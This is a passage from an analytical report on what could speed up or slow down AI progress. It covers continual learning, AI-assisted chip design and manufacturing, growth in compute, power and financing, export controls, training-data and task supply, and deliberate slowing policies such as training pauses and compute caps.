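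*Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues the opposite, that methods for updating weights may be closer to working than most people assume. The 2026 experiments don't settle this. They reduce forgetting considerably, but lasting improvement from open-ended work also requires a reliable way to tell good work from bad, which better training algorithms alone don't provide.

Patel expects no sudden jump. In December 2025 he predicted that laboratories would release early versions of continual learning within a year, that rivals would quickly copy them, and that human-level learning could take another five to ten years. Inkling and the LoRA products loosely fit the first of these predictions.

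### What would show a change of slope

The usual benchmarks would be slow to detect continual learning because they test a fresh copy of each model. A better test would follow one deployed system for several months, giving it new tasks from the same job at regular intervals. An identical copy with fixed weights and the best available notes would get the same tasks. If the learning system's lead kept growing after the first few weeks, without any loss of old skills, it would be doing something that existing tools can't. If the two performed equally well throughout, better notes would be enough to produce the same gains.

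That would show that the AI had become more useful at one job. The rate of general progress would change only if what it learned also helped copies of it in other jobs, and if each round of learning added about as much as the last.

The Epoch index could confirm this only later, because a steeper slope at first looks much like a one-off jump. If pooled experience raised the slope from 14 points a year to 20, telling the two apart would take about two years. Faster growth in training compute could produce the same curve, so evaluators would still need the test on deployed systems to identify the cause.

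## Automated chip design and production

Training compute would grow faster if AI also improved the chips it runs on or helped to build more of them. A company can use better software within weeks, but it has to manufacture, install and power a better chip before using it.

### Three feedback loops and their delays

In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development and gives rough odds that each loop alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating. The delays in the table are approximate and based on recent projects.

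| Loop | What AI improves | Delay before it pays off | Odds of sustaining acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and code for existing chips | Days to months | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Computation per dollar or watt from each new chip | One to four years | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with the factories and power they need | Several years | About 80% |

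The slowest loop, chip production, has the best odds, probably in part because production can grow without new ideas, which get harder to find. If AI and robots did all the work of building chip factories, twice as many factories could supply the chips and machines needed to double the number again. The odds are judgments and don't cover how soon the loops would start. They also assume AI has already taken over the work, which is far from true of factory construction.

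### From design to working chips

Design ends with tape-out, when a company sends the finished layout to a factory. The factory makes masks, which are stencils used to project the circuit onto silicon wafers, and then builds up the chip layer by layer. Packaging joins the chip to its memory, and engineers test the first samples before production increases.

Bringing a new leading-edge chip design to market usually takes 18 to 36 months, a team of hundreds and well over $400 million, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* similarly gives two to three years from concept to tape-out. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, was developed much faster. OpenAI (2026) counts nine months from initial design to tape-out and calls this probably the fastest such project ever. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*,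 count about 16 months because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI was hiring the team.

| Step | Usual time | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Design, up to tape-out | 18 to 36 months | 9 or 16 months |
| Fabrication and packaging of first samples | Roughly 4 to 6 months | About 6 months |
| Tape-out to large volumes | One to two years | About 25 months, on current plans |
| A new factory | Three years or more | Not needed |

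Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025, and by August 2026 OpenAI had been testing samples for three months. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow through 2027, with most of the chips arriving at the end of the year. An experienced company can move faster after tape-out. Nvidia finished taping out its Rubin chip in October 2025 and began shipping systems to customers about ten months later. New factories take the longest to bring into production. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024.

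These later steps limit what faster design can achieve. Krishna and colleagues forecast that AI agents will cut design time for even the most complex chips to between 3 and 6 months. Using the midpoints of the current and forecast ranges, design would shrink from 27 months to 4.5, a sixfold speed-up. If large volumes still arrive 25 months after tape-out, the whole project shrinks from 52 months to 29.5, which is only 1.8 times as fast. If the project is instead measured to first shipments, which take Nvidia ten months after tape-out, it shrinks from 37 months to 14.5.

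It is unclear how much of the speed of Jalapeño's development came from AI. OpenAI credits its own models, close work between its software and hardware teams, and the experience of its partner Broadcom. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the time its models saved was "very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. The only design figures OpenAI has given are that AI help made one kind of computing block 8% smaller and another 10% smaller. These figures don't show how much time the models saved.

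### What AI does at each stage of design

Architects first decide what a chip should contain, such as how many arithmetic units and how much memory. AI agents were poor at this in late 2025. Design Conductor, an agent from the company Verkor, took 12 hours to turn a 219-word document into the full layout of a simple processor, about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. But it needed very exact instructions, and sometimes produced a much slower processor when they didn't explicitly limit the clock cycles per instruction. The layout also used an academic model of a manufacturing process, so no factory could make it as it stood.

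A rebuilt version with newer models did better five months later. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, gave it a page of instructions and a description of a method for compressing a language model's working memory. In 80 hours it worked out an architecture, wrote and tested the logic, and fitted the design onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. It still sometimes set clock speed targets too high, and Verkor found that human review was the main bottleneck. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person also set the goals, proposed features and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design and testing.

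The next stage is logic design, in which engineers write code that describes what the circuit computes and stores on each clock cycle. Agents can now do short logic design exercises. *BEHAVE* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra solved 95.7% to 99.4% of the tasks in three older benchmarks on its first submission, and 85% in a harder new one.

Complete designs are much harder. In *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had four agents make 9,136 attempts to build hardware that runs small language models. The overall score multiplies the share of attempts that produced a correct design by the share that made a correct design at least 5% faster with almost no extra area. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 25 out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored below 17. Multiplying the shares makes these results look worse than they are, since an agent that succeeded half the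 time at both tasks would score 25. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent on a different test scored 16.6%.

Verification, the search for design errors, often takes more than half of the money spent on a chip. To fix an error in a finished chip, the chipmaker has to produce new silicon, rather than send out an update as a software company can. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set of masks for the most advanced process costs over $30 million. A 10% chance of a fatal bug therefore adds over $3 million to the expected cost in masks alone, and the replacement chip takes months to make.

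AIChipBench shows why agents aren't yet reliable enough for automated chip design. A chip that runs a language model stores values at each step and uses them later. In one example, a faulty circuit saved the wrong value at the second step but still produced correct words until the sixth, so a short test of its output would have missed the fault. When Wang and colleagues used new inputs and conditions to retest 69 designs that had passed every check, 45 failed. When the tests showed agents the first wrong stored value, the share of accepted designs rose by 25 to 47 percentage points and the agent time needed for each accepted design halved.

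Those results suggest that better tools could bring large gains without better models. Checking hardware is also slow, which limits how often an agent can learn from its mistakes. One full check of a fairly small design took 162 minutes, so an agent could run only four in a 12-hour attempt. Faster computers help somewhat. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) reports that two widely used verification programs ran 1.5 times as fast on Nvidia's new processors.

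Layout turns the logic into a physical arrangement of components and wires. Commercial software has automated much of this for decades, and the new agents mostly operate that software. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) finds that the agents from the main suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all still rely on older tools to check their work. Synopsys plans to make its seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). These products are too new for there to be good evidence of how much time they save.

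### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip, Google's system for one part of chip layout, places a chip's large blocks, such as memories, on a grid one at a time. Another program then spreads out the smaller components. AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for short wires and uncrowded layouts, so practice on earlier chips should make it better at new ones. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared it with layouts that Google's engineers had refined over several weeks. The version published in *Nature* in 2021 reported that AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than human ones in under six hours.

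Outside researchers couldn't confirm this. A 2023 study by a group that included the chip-design researcher Andrew Kahng found that AlphaChip did no better than older methods, including simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps mostly those that help. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), who created AlphaChip, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the group hadn't run the method properly. They said it had skipped the practice stage, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and tested on outdated chip technology. They noted that practice had cut the time to a good layout of one processor from 48 hours to 6. *Nature* investigated the original paper and upheld it.

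The critics then repeated their tests with the pretrained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues doubled the training time and added designs in newer technology. They used 256 processes to collect training data, and argue that using fewer than 512 affects only speed. Annealing and human experts still beat AlphaChip, with far less computing power. As of November 2025, Google hadn't released all of the original data and code.

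The best evidence for AlphaChip is Google's own use of it. Google used its layouts for 10 blocks in one generation of its AI chip, the TPU, then 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Goldie and colleagues say the chip team took a long time to trust the system, and Google has little reason to accept worse layouts in such an expensive project. This is convincing evidence that AlphaChip works on Google's chips, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative, because nobody outside Google can test other methods on the same blocks. Annealing did better in the public tests. The dispute has limited importance for the rate of AI progress, since even instant layout would shorten only one stage of chip development.

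### Software for existing chips pays off sooner

Google DeepMind has used its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, on both hardware and software. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best become the starting point for further changes.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the agent made a key piece of Gemini's low-level code 23% faster. That code took up only about 5% of training time, so Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The agent also sped up another widely used piece of code by up to 32.5%. Optimizing such code took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. AlphaEvolve improved job scheduling enough to recover 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent took two days to find better rules for managing fast temporary storage, a job that used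 to take people months.

AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit, and in May 2025 Google said it would use the change in an upcoming TPU. A year later, Jeff Dean still described the chips that contain an AlphaEvolve circuit as "next-generation", while the agent's code changes were already running on existing chips.

Jalapeño shows the same difference in speed. OpenAI's Codex writes much of the chip's low-level code, and in less than two weeks Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double in some settings. A revised version of the hardware, about 25% more efficient, was still in the factory nine months after the first tape-out. But tuning code brings mostly one-off gains, and only new hardware can raise the limit on them.

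### What faster chip progress would add

Suppose the computation a new chip delivers per dollar doubles every 24 months, and AI then shortens the doubling time to 12 months. With a two-year delay, chips on sale keep improving at the old rate for two years before they start improving faster.

| Years from now | Doubling every 24 months | Doubling every 12 months, no delay | Doubling every 12 months, after two years |
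|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |

With the same budgets and algorithms, faster chip progress would make effective compute after four years 4 times what it would be at the old pace, or only 2 times with the delay. The gain is smaller still for a company that keeps using older chips. If it spends the same amount each year and keeps every chip it bought over the four years, its average chip improves 2.6-fold at the old pace and 3.9-fold with the delayed speed-up, so the speed-up makes its average chip only 1.5 times better.

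By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an extra factor of 2 is worth about four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. This excludes indirect benefits, such as being able to run more experiments. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, doubling experiment compute makes algorithms improve 1.37 times as fast, even with no extra researchers. With or without these indirect benefits, most of the gain would come after the first four years.

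### Laboratories, robots and suppliers

A chip designer works within a manufacturing process that somebody else has developed. Engineers improve that process by finding new materials or better settings for steps such as etching, where a machine cuts tiny features with charged gas. They choose settings, run test wafers, measure the results and try again. An AI could choose the tests, but it would need a laboratory to run them. Testing a change that affects later steps may also require sending a wafer through the whole factory, which takes months.

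Most evidence so far that AI can help with this work comes from simulations. In 2023, researchers at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, had engineers and algorithms compete to tune a simulated etching step at the lowest cost. Experienced engineers did better at the start, and algorithms did better near the end. Letting an engineer begin and an algorithm finish halved the cost compared with the engineer alone. Current models might need less help, but simulations leave out broken machines and misleading measurements. More recently, the semiconductor company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the printing of circuit patterns, several times faster.

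Robots already carry out some materials experiments without people. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixed and heated powders around the clock for 17 days to make compounds that software had selected. Other chemists disputed whether the compounds were new, partly because the automated analysis of the products was unreliable. Mixing and heating powders is much simpler than depositing and etching films a few atoms thick, and making a compound doesn't show that a factory can use it.

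Advanced chip factories have long moved wafers automatically, so robots would save little time on that task. People still construct the buildings, install and repair the machines, and work out why too many chips fail. A robot would need far more dexterity to repair a broken vacuum pump than to move a box of wafers along a fixed track. The machines come from specialised companies with long supply chains. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, depends on thousands of suppliers. If those suppliers did not speed up too, they would delay a fully automated production loop.

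### Whether hardware could bring a later acceleration

The argument for a large acceleration is that hardware and software gains multiply. Chips that deliver twice as much computation can run twice as many AI researchers and experiments, which doubles the rate of algorithmic improvement under Greenblatt's rule. Chips built only for running models also contribute. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Jalapeño isn't designed for training, but the chip provides the kind of computing that AI researchers need to run.

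Companies can also overlap their projects. OpenAI is already far into its second chip and has begun to plan a third, so it could release a new chip every year even if each took three years to develop. Overlap lets improvements arrive steadily after the first delay, though each idea still takes just as long to reach a finished chip. Cheaper design would also make it worthwhile to build chips for uses that are now too small to justify the cost.

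Physical limits are the main reason to expect slower gains. Better-designed chips still compete for the same production lines, memory and packaging. Finished chips also need electricity, and Shan and colleagues report that grid connections repeatedly take longer than building the data centre. A very capable AI might ease some of these limits, for example by getting more working chips out of existing factories. It would have more trouble shortening the months a wafer spends in production or the years it takes to build a plant.

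The AI Futures forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If agents began a chip in December 2026 and finished the design in 4.5 months, the first systems would ship in early 2028 at Nvidia's pace, and large volumes would arrive in 2029 at OpenAI's pace. Chips that today's agents design from scratch therefore can't cause a software acceleration in 2027. They could matter a great deal if software research runs short of compute, because hardware would then limit progress. In that case, the time from tape-out to large volumes would be a better sign of acceleration than the time agents take to design a chip.

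## What could slow progress

Every acceleration described so far happened while compute was growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth slowed, developers would lose a direct source of better models and could not run many of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Developers can also slow down on purpose, and Anthropic has taken some first steps toward doing so.

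### How much progress depends on growing compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a simple relationship:

horizon growth = γ × (training compute growth + algorithmic growth).

These are growth rates of logarithms, so going from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate. The number γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon 10^0.454, or about 2.8, times as long.

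They then assume that experiment compute is the only thing that limits algorithmic research. After a while, algorithms improve at r times the rate at which experiment compute grows, where r is the return to research. If both kinds of compute grow together,

horizon growth = γ(1 + r) × compute growth.

When r is 0.95, as estimated for OpenAI, about half of the progress comes directly from training compute and the other half from algorithms. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the algorithmic share was similar. But in this model algorithmic progress also comes from compute, so slower compute growth reduces both halves. The horizon doubles every 6.8 months if compute grows fourfold a year, close to the old seven-month trend, but every 13.6 months if compute grows twofold.

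Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. It projects that AI systems will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

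Those dates already look too late. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would go from week-long to month-long checkable tasks by about mid-2027. The proportional relationship is also less certain than it looks. Compute and the time horizon both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so they would appear proportional whether or not one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues tested the relationship separately by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, but two families are not much evidence, and the gains levelled off slightly among the largest models. If that levelling is real, the slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

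The assumption that labour doesn't matter is the weakest part. It rules out a software intelligence explosion, and METR has since found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. If the model includes human researchers, whose numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, the result changes only slightly, and halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AIs that do research could change the result much more.

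### Is the supply of compute slowing?

Growth in AI chip sales has slowed since 2023 but is still fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies were rushing to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

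Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates much faster growth in the capacity to run AI agents. The 4.6 covers all chips sold to date, while the 2.5 covers only each quarter's new chips. That difference explains little of the gap, because the raw computing power of all chips grew 2.6-fold over the same year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Most of the gap comes from what the two estimates count. The estimate of raw computing power counts arithmetic operations per second. But for each token a model writes, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the data stored about the text so far, so its speed often depends on how fast it can move data, which newer chips do much better. By these estimates, the average chip in use could do about 1.8 times as much agent work for the same amount of arithmetic as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6). Bogaart, Mantell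 and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, similarly warn that arithmetic speed can greatly understate improvements in running models.

This helps pretraining less than it helps reinforcement learning and AI systems that do research, which both spend much of their compute generating tokens. Pretraining processes many tokens at once and depends more on arithmetic. Li expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow because it came largely from replacing older designs.

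A leading laboratory can also grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power recently grew around fourfold a year. If a company with 10% of the world's AI compute kept that up while the total grew 2.6-fold a year, it would hold all of it in a little over five years. Its growth would have to slow before then, though not necessarily next year. Competition with customers for chips is a more immediate constraint on research. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so using a chip for research means giving up more and more revenue.

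### A worked example: slower compute against faster research

Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to bigger training runs. On that split, if AI made algorithms improve twice as fast, overall progress would be 1.67 times as fast. METR's main estimates imply the same multiple for Anthropic.

If the company's compute growth falls from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip sales are growing, the contribution of bigger training runs drops at once from 0.33 to 0.19. This is because 2.5-fold growth is 57% of fivefold growth on a logarithmic scale. The effect on algorithms takes longer. After a year, the company has half the experiment compute it would otherwise have had. By Greenblatt's rule, algorithms then improve at 73% (0.5^0.45) of the rate they would have reached.

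| Situation | Training runs | Algorithms | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI, fast compute growth | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| AI doubles algorithmic progress | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Compute growth falls: immediately | 0.19 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Six months later | 0.19 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| A year later | 0.19 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

The slowdown cancels about a fifth of the gain from AI at first and about three-quarters after a year. Returning to a pace of 1.67 would require researcher uplift to rise from 3.5 to about 7.5 within that year. That is possible, given how fast uplift seems to have grown in 2026. The example also ignores any improvement in the AI researchers themselves and the easy ideas that slower research would leave for later. Even so, someone watching only the overall pace could conclude that AI had stopped helping when it was still doubling the rate of algorithmic progress.

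### Electricity and construction

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power drawn by AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to what New York state uses. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold each year, so more efficient hardware contributed only about a 1.3-fold gain a year. If the whole industry's chips improve at that rate and its compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, its power use will have to nearly double every year, reaching the equivalent of seven New York states in three years.

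In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that compute scaling would soon slow, partly because bigger projects take longer to build. At fivefold growth a year, compute rises tenfold in about 17 months. If the next tenfold increase took six months longer, growth would fall to about 3.3-fold a year, even if no project failed or ran out of money.

There is little sign of this yet. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* found that the computing power of Google's chips shipped by Broadcom doubled in a single quarter of 2026. But the single-site record is growing 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than training compute, which is growing fivefold. Developers can make up the difference by training for longer, using more of each site or connecting several sites, though the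 first two have obvious limits. Slow grid connections, which Shan and colleagues describe, could delay new sites even when the chips are ready.

### Money

Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, companies have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of it could easily spread.

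The laboratories depend on this money too. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge, so it is little evidence of whether the business can pay for its compute. The $895 billion of future spending commitments is more worrying, since it equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

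Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and has reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $640 billion, and revenue would have to triple in each of those years to match it. Revenue grew 47% in the latest quarter, which would be enough if it continued, since it compounds to 4.7-fold a year. But that was down from 144% the quarter before, and a few more drops like that would force Anthropic to slow its spending or find investors willing to cover the gap.

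A financial shock would probably take a while to affect AI capabilities, because the chips already installed would keep working. If quarterly chip sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stayed flat, total capacity would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.45-fold in the second, assuming nobody retired old chips. Laboratories that had to cut their research budgets would be affected much sooner. They could also lose the chips they rent if a supplier failed, though someone else would presumably buy the chips.

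### Export controls

American export controls mainly slow Chinese developers, who are not at the frontier. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting chips abroad. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

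The controls could slow the affected companies considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access entirely. That estimate describes the worst case, and a company has reasons to exaggerate such harm. The controls might also help American laboratories by leaving more chips for them to buy.

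Export controls could still affect the frontier indirectly. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can slow down without undue risk because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If that is right, export controls make it less risky for American companies to slow down deliberately, which may matter more for the rate of progress than their effect on Moonshot.

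### Training data and tasks

More compute helps less if the supply of text doesn't grow with it. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, developers use extra pretraining compute most efficiently when they increase model size and the amount of text in equal proportion, so the text needed grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer needs 2.2 times as much text each year and 11 times as much after three years.

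The Llama models in Whitfill and colleagues' test show what a data shortage might look like. Meta trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions on the same text, and extra compute lengthened the time horizon less at the top of the range. Correcting for the mismatch between text and model size improved the fit. Some levelling remained, and three models can't establish its cause, but a data shortage would have this effect. Synthetic text, better filtering and moving compute into reinforcement learning could ease such a shortage.

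Reinforcement learning also has a problem with task supply, because developers have to keep replacing tasks the model has mastered with harder ones. Models outgrew METR's revised task collection within months, which suggests how hard it is to keep up. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps growing tenfold a year, a laboratory that now trains on 40-hour tasks would want 400-hour ones next year. Cursor's use of AI to build coding environments shows a way around this for software. For work that a program can't check, the supply of tasks looks like a more serious limit than the supply of text. It could also become a problem just as the cheap increases in reinforcement-learning compute run out.

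### Deliberate slowing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

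The second essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

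Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller estimate: in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Both estimates can be right, because a rival can gain weeks on Anthropic's next model while the arrival of dangerous AI is hardly delayed.

The reason is that Anthropic paused one activity and research went on. During the six weeks, its staff can keep testing ideas and improving existing models with reinforcement learning. The chips reserved for pretraining can run experiments instead, and the run starts in January with better methods than it would have used in November. What the company loses is mainly six weeks of help from the new model. As a rough sum,

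days lost = length of the delay × (1 − old research pace ÷ new research pace).

If the new model would have made research 6% faster, delaying it by 42 days sets research back by 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days. If it would have doubled the pace, the setback is 21 days. This calculation is far simpler than the AI Futures model, but it shows how a six-week pause can set research back by only a few days, and why the same pause would matter more later, when each new model speeds up research more. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was a change of plan at all, since a company that had just finished a pretraining run might spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell without seeing how Anthropic uses its chips.

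*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before doing research on improving capabilities with any model that advances the frontier. A single wait causes little delay, but the wait recurs with every such model and applies directly to AI that improves AI. It also matters more as progress speeds up. Fourteen days is 8% of a six-month step, but it is longer than the entire fifth step in the naive extrapolation to superintelligence, which lasts 11 days.

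| Policy | Estimated delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Estimated delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, with wide uncertainty. Amodei proposes legislating the longer wait, and Lifland's estimate generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law would also bind competitors, whereas if one company waits alone, the frontier keeps advancing at the other companies' pace.

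Limiting the compute used for capabilities research affects experiments, AI researchers and training runs together. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company starts at 64%, so it would have to move more than three-quarters of that compute to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap, which slows research immediately, with waiting periods, whose effect builds up over time.

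All of these estimates come from forecasters who favour slowing down, using a model that had assigned a very low probability to the current speed-up. The ranking of the policies is more believable than the exact delays, since it follows from how much of the research process each policy affects. Pausing the release of finished models, which Anthropic has also done, affects almost none of it. If other companies did the same, the public Epoch Capabilities Index would flatten while the unreleased models kept improving at the old rate.
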